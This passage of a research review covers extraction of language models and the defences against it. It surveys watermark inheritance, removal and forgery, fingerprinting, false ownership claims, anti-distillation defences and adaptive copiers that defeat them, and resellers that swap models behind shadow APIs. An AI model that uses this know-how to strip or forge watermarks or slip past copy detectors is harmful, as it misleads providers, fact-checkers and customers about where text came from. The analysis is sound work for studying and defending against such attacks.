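| Ordinary paraphrase of the training text | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 3.40 |
| Paraphrase aimed at the watermark | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Correction of the finished copy's word choices | 0.012 | 4.02 |

Paraphrasing made the copy lose much of what it had learned, while correcting its output caused no loss on this test. Correction seems to have left a weak trace of the watermark with this window, although Pan and colleagues conclude that it removes the watermark thoroughly. In their results, the p-value fell from 0.10 at 10,000 tokens to 0.012 at 30,000, as one would expect if a trace remained. At that rate, $z$ would pass 4 at about 100,000 tokens, which a provider could easily collect. With a window one token longer, though, they found no trace even in a million tokens.

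A copier can also weaken a watermark unintentionally by training on several targets. When Pan and colleagues trained a copy on equal amounts of text from two targets with different watermarks, both watermarks became harder to detect. In one case the p-value rose from about $10^{-10}$ to 0.003. Adding more targets made detection harder still and did not harm the copy's performance. This matters because, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese labs collected answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok at the same time. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) develops tests for watermarks that a copy has only partly inherited, but even a better test is limited by how much of the signal remains.

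### Forged watermarks

If a copy can learn the target's watermark, its owner can use the copy to write text that seems to come from the target. Suppose a copy of Claude writes a fake medical leaflet, and a fact-checker's detector finds Claude's watermark in it. The fact-checker would naturally conclude that Claude wrote the leaflet, and Anthropic would be blamed for advice that Claude might have refused to give.

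*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker can study a target model's answers to work out roughly which tokens its watermark favours, then write new text that favours the same tokens. The attack cost less than $50 and forged watermarks with an average success rate of over 80%, including in schemes that researchers had considered safe. Knowing the favoured tokens also helps an attacker remove a watermark.

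*DITTO* (2025) uses distillation to forge watermarks. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model first learned the watermark of an 8-billion-parameter one. The attack then transferred the learned watermark to a separate model and amplified it. Amplification helps because most copies inherit a watermark too faintly for a detector to find in a single page. Amplification may be unnecessary for a watermark like the one in *WoE Wrote It?*, where the detector already flagged about four in five of the copy's texts.

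The available protections all have drawbacks. A provider can keep its key secret and restrict access to the detector, which Anthropic offers mainly to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers. This stops forgers from testing their forgeries against the detector, but they can still learn the watermark from the model's answers. A longer window makes the watermark harder to learn, and for the same reason harder to find in a copy. A watermark that passes easily into copies is poor evidence that a text came from the original model, because the copies' text can carry it too.

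A provider could also search its records for the disputed text. If Anthropic had stored every answer, it could check whether Claude ever wrote the leaflet. But some customers use Claude only on condition that Anthropic doesn't store their conversations.

### Checking a watermark without the key

An accused company cannot easily check a watermark claim, because the accuser holds the key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to determine from the outside whether Claude's text is watermarked. In the test, the model wrote a sentence containing a string of digits and then chose one of four words, such as names of fruit. If the text is watermarked, the digits just before the choice should bias it in a consistent direction.

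The published test found no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked, although it easily found the same type of watermark in an open model. Desyatirikov identified one possible reason. SynthID-Text does not mark a choice of token if the same preceding tokens have occurred before. If a provider's software also counts the tokens in the customer's prompt, a sentence that the model copies from the prompt will be unmarked, and the test looks for the watermark in such copied sentences.

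He redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble the digits itself. The last digit now shifted Fable's choices by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 for two Claude models that were not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, which broke a rule he had set in advance. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of 59 points, so a large shift alone does not prove that a model is watermarked. He declared the result inconclusive. After Anthropic watermarked the other two models, one of them showed a shift as large as Fable's, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation.

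If careful outside researchers cannot determine whether a model has the watermark its owner claims, a rival accused of inheriting that watermark has little hope of refuting the accusation alone. Someone independent would need the watermark's key to check it.

### Resemblance without a watermark

A provider that never marked its text can still compare a suspect model's answers with those of its own model. *ProFLingo* (2024) distinguishes signatures that an owner plants in a model from fingerprints that an owner finds in it. Fingerprints have the advantage that the provider can look for them after the model has been copied.

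DuFFin (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a suspect model's answers to a set of diagnostic questions match the target's. The questions have to be ones that unrelated models would answer differently. Nearly every model gives Paris as the capital of France, so a match on that question is not useful evidence of copying.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. If two unrelated models both got the same 20 multiple-choice questions wrong, and each chose at random among three wrong options, they would pick the same one about 7 times. The chance of 17 or more matches would be about 3 in a million. Real models, however, train on much of the same web text and repeat the same popular misconceptions, so two unrelated models might match on 14 of the 20. This is why Liu and colleagues included unrelated models as controls when they tested DuFFin against several extraction methods.

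Planted question-answer pairs avoid this problem. The owner trains its model to answer an odd question in an odd way, such as replying "seven herons" when asked for the colour of Tuesday's umbrella. No unrelated model would do that by chance. But an obvious pair is easy for an opponent to spot and remove, while a subtle one may not survive changes to the model. *DNF* (2026) proposes a compromise that combines a particular style of question with a particular meaning, and reports that its pairs are relatively resistant to fine-tuning and merging with other models.

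People do those things to a model whose weights they already have. Someone extracting a model through an API starts from a different model and trains it only on the answers they collect, so they will probably never ask the planted question. Planted pairs are therefore better for catching someone who has taken or relabelled a model file than for detecting a distilled copy.

A distilled copy picks up the original model's habits of style, as the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT showed. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. With ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer barely reduced its accuracy, which suggests that much of the difference between the models is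 in their choice of words. According to *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), such habits persist across different kinds of prompts.

Recognising which known model wrote a text is easier than proving that one model was copied from another. A classifier trained on five models must assign every text to one of the five, even if an unrelated sixth model wrote it. Two models can also sound alike because their developers fine-tuned them on the same public conversations, and a copier can retrain its model to write in another style. These classifiers are most useful for choosing which suspects to examine more closely. Customers can use similar signals to test whether an endpoint runs the promised model, which is simpler because they can compare its output with the real model's.

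### Models that give another model's name

When users ask a new model who made it, it sometimes answers that it is ChatGPT or Claude. Screenshots of such answers spread quickly because they seem to show that the model was copied. Zhao and colleagues note that some models suspected of copying show identity traits strikingly similar to the original provider's, though particular claims are contested.

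When a language model gives its name, it is producing a likely continuation of the conversation, so its developer has to teach it the right name or supply it in the instructions. Since late 2022, people have posted large numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, many of them containing sentences such as "I am a language model trained by OpenAI". A model that learned from the web may repeat that sentence even if its developer never sent a request to OpenAI.

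A model may call itself ChatGPT because it was copied through extraction, but independent models can say the same, so the name is weak evidence of copying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of copies sometimes call themselves ChatGPT and that 40% of independent models do too. Hearing the name then doubles the odds of copying. If the probability of copying was 10% before, it is now about 18%.

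The right name is equally weak evidence of where a model came from. A copier can search its training data for "OpenAI" and delete those examples in minutes, and an honest company that builds an app on Claude may tell the model to introduce itself by the app's name. A self-description would be stronger evidence if it included something that had never appeared in public text.

### False accusations

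Researchers long designed ownership tests to catch thieves who try to hide that they have copied a model. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, considered a dishonest accuser instead. In many schemes the accuser chooses the test questions, and so can use *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to cause a particular error. Some of these cause the same error in many unrelated models. An accuser can register several of them as its own model's fingerprint, then present the same errors in a competitor's product as evidence of copying.

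The attack succeeded every time against schemes that follow the common pattern, and also worked against Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, Rekognition. *FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three other tests. After the attack, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real derivatives did, and sometimes closer. The paper proposes requiring the suspect's answers to match a specific signature fixed in advance, which is harder to arrange than simple agreement. Much of this work concerns image models, but a language-model test that lets the accuser pick the questions is open to the same abuse.

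An honest provider can also wrongly conclude that a model is a copy. If it tests 50 independently developed models with a false-alarm rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be flagged as a copy. Announcing that result without mentioning the other 49 tests would be misleading, even if the announcement were true. The provider should report how many models it tested and, when the number is large, require stronger evidence before calling any of them a copy.

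To make a fair accusation, a provider must fix its test before it examines the suspect model. It could deposit the questions, the key and the failure threshold with an outside party so that nobody can adjust them later. That party should run the same test on models that cannot be copies, including some from the suspect's own family and some trained on recent web text. If the test looks for a watermark, the party should also try decoy keys. The accused company should get the results and a chance to explain them.

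Web text matters as a control because people now publish marked Claude text every day. A developer that collects web pages will collect some of it, and a sensitive enough test might find the watermark in the developer's model. A company might also have trained on marked answers with the owner's permission, or bought them from a supplier without knowing where they came from. If a company secretly resold Claude, its output would carry the watermark at full strength even though the company hadn't trained a model.

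Even a sound watermark test shows at most that a model learned from the target's text. To call this extraction, the provider also needs evidence from accounts, payments and requests that the developer took the text without permission.

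## How the defences against copying perform in common tests

Trace rewriting is a defence that rewords a model's reasoning before customers see it. In its developers' own tests, it cut a copy's accuracy in school mathematics from 57.7% to 8.6%, according to *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). In a benchmark from October 2026, it lowered copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

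Both results can be right. The developers' copy started from Llama-3.2-3B, which solves under 1% of these problems without further training in Allouah and colleagues' set-up, so almost all of its ability to solve them came from the target. The benchmark's copies started from a larger and more capable model, and their score is an average over six tests, five of them multiple-choice.

Assumptions about the copier matter just as much. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, list three that papers often leave unstated: how many requests the copier can send, how many different questions it has, and what the interface allows. They tested antidistillation sampling, which picks words that are bad for training a copy, with the models and data its developers had used. The defence had seemed to cut a copy's accuracy by about 40% when it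 cut the target's accuracy by 20%. But when the copier could send twice as many requests as it had questions, which let it ask again after a wrong answer, the copy regained almost all its lost accuracy at the three weakest of the five defence settings.

### Six ways of copying under equal conditions

The October benchmark, by Liu and colleagues, gives six copying methods the same target, the same starting model and the same number of queries, usually 1,000. For this comparison, the target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and every copy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both open models from Meta. Most of the queries came from a shared pool, made up of 80% real chatbot requests and 20% questions from public test collections. QEDKS generated its own queries.

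Capability is the average score on six tests of science, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, pronoun use and mathematics. For fidelity, the researchers put 3,000 other prompts to the target and the copy and compared the answers with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by meaning. They rescaled its result $F$ as

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{F-b}{1-b},$$

where $b$ is the typical score of two unrelated sentences. Identical texts get 1, and texts no more alike than random sentences get about 0. A third measure, repetition, is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that duplicate others in the same answer.

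| Method | Average accuracy (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) | Mathematics, GSM8K (%) | Fidelity | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (plain imitation) | 61.1 | 58.6 | 84.8 | 0.337 | 12 |
| SODA | 61.1 | 58.5 | 85.1 | 0.338 | 12 |
| Model Leeching | 61.1 | 63.4 | 77.5 | 0.073 | 6 |
| QEDKS | 59.1 | 58.5 | 84.1 | 0.349 | 12 |
| LoRD | 57.4 | 46.4 | 84.5 | 0.289 | 19 |
| GAD | 55.8 | 35.1 | 86.1 | 0.148 | 56 |

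Model Leeching ties for the best accuracy but has the worst fidelity, because it trains only on bare answers. SODA matches plain imitation almost exactly. Liu and colleagues started it from the finished SeqKD copy, and its extra training changed very little.

GAD did best in mathematics, but on MMLU it scored within about ten points of the 25% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence against the method because its developers trained on 200 times as many questions.

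More queries did not reliably help:

| Method | Accuracy with 100 queries (%) | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity with 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7 | 61.1 | 56.3 | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

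A copy trained by SeqKD on ten times as many of the target's answers resembled the target less, which is odd. Its repetition also rose from 12% to 46%, so something may have gone wrong in training.

### What the copies could do before they copied anything

The scores after 100 queries are suspiciously high. SeqKD updated the copy's parameters once for every 32 answers, so 100 answers allowed three or four small updates. The copy could hardly have learned much from them, yet it scored 60.7%. All four methods also had nearly the same fidelity at that point. The simplest explanation is that the starting model already scored about 60% and wrote like the target, since Meta had trained both.

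The benchmark's tables, including those in the appendices, give no accuracy for the untrained model. Kurt (2026) tested it in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, using mostly default settings. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) and Meta's own report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), tested it after showing it several worked examples, which usually raises scores.

| Test | Untrained model, Kurt's settings (%) | Untrained model, other two sources (%) | The six copies (%) |
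|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 72.5 | 80.5 | 66.4–72.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.5 | 68.3–69.4 | 35.1–63.4 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun use) | Not tested | 78.1 | 61.0–68.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77.6 | 82.8–84.5 | 77.5–86.1 |

No copy beat the untrained model on HellaSwag or MMLU. The settings differ, so a gap of a few points means little. But copying apparently taught these models almost nothing, and GAD and LoRD probably made them worse.

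This affects every defence result in the benchmark. Let $a_0$ be the starting model's score, $a_1$ the score of a copy trained on ordinary answers, and $a_d$ the score of a copy trained on defended ones. The share of the copier's gain that the defence blocks is

$$\frac{a_1-a_d}{a_1-a_0}.$$

If $a_1$ and $a_0$ are about equal, there is no gain to block, and even a perfect defence would look useless.

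Extraction can work much better than this. Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its score on GSM8K rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%. Training on bare questions and answers raised the score only to 3.4%, so the model trained on the outputs had learned more than the expected answer format.

The benchmark also contains two scores, 61.1% and 58.3%, for what should be the same copy, a SeqKD model trained on 1,000 unaltered answers from the Llama target. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference, so any change of less than three points may be noise.

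### Altered and shortened answers

To test the defences, Liu and colleagues switched to a Qwen target with 72 billion parameters and a Qwen starting model with 7 billion. They altered the target's answers with antidistillation sampling, DOGe or trace rewriting, then trained copies by three methods. The table shows how many points each defence lowered or raised average accuracy.

| Copying method | Accuracy with unaltered answers (%) | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
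|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| SODA | 57.7 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS had an effect larger than the unexplained gap between the two baselines. It also reduced the QEDKS copy's fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074. Liu and colleagues conclude that how well these defences work depends on the attack. But without a defence, the SeqKD copy had a fidelity of −0.019 and the SODA copy 0.043, so neither wrote like the target anyway. The benchmark also gives no accuracy for the altered answers, so it doesn't measure how much worse they would be for honest customers.

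Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured that loss and used 10,000 prompts. The target was Qwen3-14B and the copies started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang tried nine settings of simpler defences: paraphrasing answers, replacing some with deliberately wrong ones, cutting them short, and returning only the final answer. The strongest setting of each gave these results:

| Defence | Copy's mathematics (%) | Copy's programming (%) | Mathematics in the answers customers receive (%) |
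|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60 |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68 |
| Final answer only | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Deliberately wrong answers lowered the mathematics score of the model served to customers by 18 points and that of the copy by about one. They did make the copy somewhat worse at conversation, where its score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. The apparent gains in programming are tiny, since 2.4 points on that test is four problems.

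Returning only the final answer was the one defence that clearly weakened the copy. Jiang attributes this to the missing reasoning, but the last column casts doubt on that explanation. The target's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, though deleting the working from a finished solution should not change whether its final answer is right. The program that removed the working may also have removed many answers, or left them in a form the grader could not read. If so, the copy was trained on broken data, and the experiment is weak evidence about providers that hide reasoning and return a complete answer.

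Like the benchmark, *DistillGuard* does not report the starting model's score, though Jiang says the copy that scored 31.4% was worse than that model. Jiang also tested only a copier who asks each question once and trains on the answers without filtering them, and acknowledges that a more careful copier would do better.

### Copiers who adapt

Allouah and colleagues tested one simple kind of care. Their adaptive copier sends no extra queries and trains on the same altered answers, but gives more weight to the useful ones. The value $v_i$ of answer $i$ is an estimate of how much a small training step on it would improve the copy on a separate set of questions. Within each small group of answers, the weights are

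$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta v_j}},$$

where $\eta$ controls how selective the copier is. If $\eta$ is 0.5 and two answers have values of 2 and 0, the first gets 73% of the weight. A copier who ignores quality would give each half.

They used this copier against antidistillation sampling and a cheaper defence of their own called *Product-of-Experts*. It mixes the target's probabilities with those of a small model:

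$$p_{\text{new}}(v)\propto p_{\text{target}}(v)^{1-\gamma}\,p_{\text{small}}(v)^{\gamma}.$$

Suppose the target gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the small model gives them 40% and 60%. With $\gamma=0.5$, the mixture gives 62% and 38%. This lowers the probability of the choices that a small model would not have made, which are the ones a copy can learn most from. The copies started from Llama-3.2-3B.

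| Test and defence | Target's accuracy (%) | Ordinary copy (%) | Adaptive copy (%) | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

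These researchers report the untrained copy's score, so readers can calculate the share of the gain each defence blocked. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling blocked 41% of an ordinary copier's gain but only 9% of an adaptive copier's. Product-of-Experts blocked 32% and 13%, respectively. A provider would lose five points of accuracy and give much slower answers in return for very little protection.

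The adaptive copier needs a separate set of questions with good solutions to estimate what is useful. Such sets are easy to find for school mathematics but much harder for tasks like legal drafting.

Simpler cleaning gave mixed results. When Allouah and colleagues discarded traces with obvious defects, ordinary copies gained only 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling. Libon and colleagues kept every trace but deleted the repetitive passages, which recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also tried an interface that lets customers write the first word of the model's answer. With this interface and enough queries, copies recovered almost completely at all five settings. DeepSeek offers this feature, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

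None of these tests included further training of the copy with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues showed that this step can undo a defence's apparent effect.

Accuracy scores alone may also not show how a defence changes the text. Allouah and colleagues examined the mathematics answers that the developers of trace rewriting had published. Rewriting had cut the median length from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. The copy's accuracy unsurprisingly fell to 8.6%, because the traces contained hardly any reasoning to learn from, and customers would have no working to check.

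Antidistillation sampling can produce garbled traces. One, for a question about aeroplane seats, repeats the word "raid" over and over. Its strength is also easy to set wrongly. When the researchers swapped the small model that guides it for an even smaller one without changing the strength, the target's accuracy fell to 21%.

### Watermarks and lineage tests after training

Liu and colleagues also tested three ways of marking the target's text so that a copy would inherit the mark. Radioactivity is the green-list watermark described earlier, GINSEW hides a wave-like pattern in the choice of words, and ADFP adds a fingerprint. None noticeably changed the copies' accuracy or left a convincing trace in them. ADFP's score was zero or close to it for every copy. GINSEW's signal was around $10^{-20}$, effectively zero, with or without the watermark.

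Radioactivity produced a false alarm, as its p-values show:

| Copy | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | $2.6\times10^{-8}$ | $2.5\times10^{-8}$ |

The watermark test flags the QEDKS copy even when its training text contained no watermark, and puts the odds of such a result arising by chance at about one in 38 million. Liu and colleagues could detect this error because they had trained a version on unwatermarked text for comparison. A provider has no unwatermarked version of a rival's model, but it could try decoy keys to check for the same error.

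The failure to find real watermarks is less surprising. The benchmark used a watermark that depends on the four preceding tokens. Sander and colleagues had found that such a watermark barely passes into a copy, and they trained on 100,000 marked answers, compared with the benchmark's 1,000. The benchmark shows that this watermark fails with little training data, but a watermark that depends on fewer tokens might have been detected with more data.

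The lineage test, DuFFin, did worse than chance. It measures how often a model picks the same option as the target on 508 multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Agreement with the target (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not a copy | 71 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, not a copy | 55 |
| QEDKS copy | 47 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, not a copy | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained starting model | 28 |
| SODA copy | 25 |
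| SeqKD copy | 25 |

If each copy is paired with each of the four other models, the copy scores higher in 2 of the 12 pairs, whereas random scores would give about 6. A provider that trusted this ranking would accuse the two Qwen chat models, which come from the same company as the target, before any of the copies.

Two of the copies agreed with the target less often than the model they started from did. They had apparently not learned the target's answers to questions of this kind, so a lineage test had little to detect. DuFFin may do better on copies that have learned more from the target.

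### The price of rewriting answers

A copier who suspects a watermark can reword the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues used the Llama models again and reworded the answers in two ways, with the paraphrasing program DIPPER and by translating them into French and back. Without a watermark or rewording, the copy had an accuracy of 58.3% and a fidelity of 0.374.

| Watermark | Accuracy and fidelity without rewriting | After DIPPER | After translation |
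|---|---|---|---|
| ADFP | 60.3%, 0.325 | 56.7%, 0.140 | 48.9%, 0.035 |
| GINSEW | 56.3%, 0.376 | 56.2%, 0.167 | 51.1%, 0.047 |
| Radioactivity | 58.1%, 0.377 | 56.1%, 0.173 | 48.6%, 0.088 |

Translation removed nearly all the resemblance to the target and left the copies five to eleven points less accurate. If the untrained model really scored about 60%, training lowered its accuracy.

Whether rewriting removes a watermark remains open, because these copies had none. Liu and colleagues say that both rewriting methods, DIPPER and translation, weakened the Radioactivity signal. But the p-value was 0.309 before rewriting, 0.528 after DIPPER and 0.797 after translation, and all three are what one would expect from a model with no watermark.

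A better rewriter would probably do less damage. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which presents a defence that changes the style of reasoning traces, describes DIPPER as a legacy attack. DIPPER did not restore the accuracy that copies lost to this defence, so the researchers also simulated a stronger attacker who rewrites the traces with a 14-billion-parameter chat model.

### Detectors that see only the questions

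The query detectors gave the benchmark's clearest result. Liu and colleagues split each copier's 1,000 queries into 20 batches of 50.

| Detector | SeqKD batches caught (%) | QEDKS batches caught (%) | Honest batches flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SEAT | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| PRADA | 5 | 0 | 25 |

QEDKS is easy to spot because it builds 498 of its 1,000 questions from templates and writes 499 as follow-ups to earlier answers. SeqKD's questions look ordinary because most of them are questions that real people had asked chatbots.

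The false-alarm rates were measured on only four honest batches, so PRADA's 25% means it wrongly flagged one batch. A detector that wrongly flags 30% of honest batches would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the four.

Two of the benchmark's researchers, Shuze Liu and Yushun Dong, had developed the MMD detector, and Dong had also helped develop QEDKS. The results do not obviously favour their work, since MMD missed every SeqKD batch. The small batches may have put MMD at a disadvantage, because it needs many queries at a time, and Liu, Guo and Dong had given it 1,500. With that many, MMD might detect SeqKD too, because a fifth of SeqKD's questions came from test collections that ordinary customers seldom quote. If a copier used only real customers' questions, that difference would disappear, and the provider would have to rely on account evidence, which the benchmark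 does not cover.

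## Services that sell one model under another's name

A reseller can pass off one model as another without copying anything. When a customer orders GPT-5, their program sends the reseller a request that names that model. Encryption protects the request only as far as the reseller, whose software decrypts it. The reseller can then forward the request to OpenAI through one of its own accounts, or send it to a cheaper model and write "GPT-5" in the part of the response that names the model. Either way, the customer gets a fluent answer in the expected format.

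The reseller also reports how many tokens the request used, which determines the bill. It can add hidden instructions to the request or edit the answer before returning it.

### What a swap saves

When researchers audited such services in late 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 and $10 per million output tokens. A customer who used 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month would have paid OpenAI $325. If a reseller charged the same price but used a small open model that cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, it would spend $18 and keep $307.

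Offering a discount gives a reseller more reason to swap models. A reseller that pays OpenAI's price and sells at 30% off takes in $227.50 from this customer and loses $97.50. To break even, it has to send about a third of the requests to the cheap model.

A seller can also cheat in milder ways. It can run a *quantized* version of an open model, which stores each parameter less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 at 4 bits, so the quantized version needs far less hardware, and its answers are often nearly as good. Many companies sell quantized models and say so. A seller can also use an older version of the model, or run the right model with less reasoning than the customer ordered. It can also substitute another model for only some requests, which saves less money but leaves most answers genuine.

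### Where cheap access comes from

Some sellers have less need to swap models because they get the real one for almost nothing. Qian (2026) reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that transfer stations usually charge 70 to 90% less than the official price. Matt Lenhard investigated the same market in July 2026. His main source was a Chinese forum thread, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

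skybrian, in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, reproduces parts of Lenhard's article. One operator offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard converts this to about $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, which cannot be right, since it would make the offer worse than paying Anthropic directly. The customer pays about 0.13 *yuan* per dollar of credit, or roughly two US cents.

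Lenhard and Qian describe several sources of such cheap access:

- Operators open accounts in bulk to collect free trial credit. Qian puts Anthropic's at $5 per account.
- They divide one $200 monthly subscription among several customers, because heavy use of a subscription costs far less than the same use through the API.
- They resell other people's unused allowances, or buy at discounts meant for companies and universities.
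- They pay with stolen cards, or pay normally and have the bank reverse the charge after using the credit.
- They pass customers' requests through a company's support chatbot if its owner has not restricted what it will answer. The owner then pays for strangers' programming questions.

The software that spreads requests over a pool of accounts is open source and has legitimate uses. Few people run every part of the operation themselves. According to Qian, some merchants supply accounts, others supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, and the transfer station buys from both. Because the work is divided this way, the trade survives bans on individual operators.

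The trade is quite open, with price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes. The ten busiest services that Lenhard tracks receive a combined 3.6 million visits a month. Okta's *free tokens for sale* finds that Chinese-language offers appear to outnumber English-language ones and to operate on a much larger scale. One directory of resellers runs a daily lottery for access keys and gives entrants a cryptographic method for checking that the draw was fair, but no comparable method for checking which model they win access to.

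Stolen access and model substitution are separate frauds, but the same seller can commit both. Qian reports that Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals" because the seller profits from the markup on access, from swapped models and inflated token counts, and from customers' logs. Developers told Qian that the logs bring in the real profit, though nobody has verified how widely operators sell them.

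### The 2026 audit of shadow APIs

Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 academic papers. They audited three in depth, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. Zhang's team sent the same questions with the same settings to these endpoints and to the official services.

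The largest gap was in medicine. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions from a US medical licensing test, while the three shadow APIs averaged 36.95% under the same model name. The worst of them scored 47.21 percentage points below Google's model. On a law test, all three scored 40 to 43 points below it. On AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics competition, service A scored 40 points below the official result for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.89 points below the official result for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Service E was much closer to the official results in mathematics and science, with an average gap of 2.64 points.

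The researchers used a program called LLMmap to find out which models were answering. It sends diagnostic questions and looks for the closest match in a library of known models. The table shows the match for each endpoint.

| Model ordered | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | As ordered | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As ordered |
| GPT-5 mini | As ordered | As ordered | GPT-5 |
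| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As ordered |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As ordered | As ordered | As ordered |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As ordered | As ordered | As ordered |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek V3, March 2025 version | As ordered | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As ordered | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check. Three others matched the right name, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones.

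Some of the failures are more suspicious than others. Service A apparently answered requests for DeepSeek-Reasoner with DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without long reasoning, and A's mathematics score collapsed, as would be expected from such a swap. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini and seems to have answered with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

In four of the eleven failures, LLMmap's match was a larger or newer model than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A seller trying to save money has little reason to make such a substitution. Either LLMmap confused closely related models or the seller routed requests carelessly. Service A is a possible exception, because it charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and could have made a profit even when supplying the newer model.

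LLMmap's match of two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B is doubtful for another reason. GLM-4-9B is a small model, yet the endpoints scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, it got 3.33% on that test, so a much stronger model than GLM-4-9B must have answered the questions. LLMmap can only return a model from its library, and it measured large distances for both endpoints, so GLM-4-9B was probably just the closest model available.

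The gap of 47.21 points, the audit's most striking number, is weak evidence of model substitution, because LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. The three services matched Google's answers at nearly the same rate (49.57% to 49.65%), so they may have bought from the same supplier, though the audit cannot establish that.

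The latest version of the paper reports only that fingerprint evidence is "consistent with deceptive model claims in a subset of audited endpoints", and it notes that inconsistent behaviour alone does not identify the model behind an endpoint. Three services are also too few to represent the whole market.

For research, it may matter little whether the seller swapped the model or degraded it. In one test with jailbreaks, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 out of 1 for harmfulness, while the shadow APIs scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who used one of them would have reported Google's model as safer than it was. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, so nobody can repeat experiments that used them.

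### Twenty resellers, tested twice

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models at 20 resellers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the genuine model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the resellers' answers with fresh ones from the official service.

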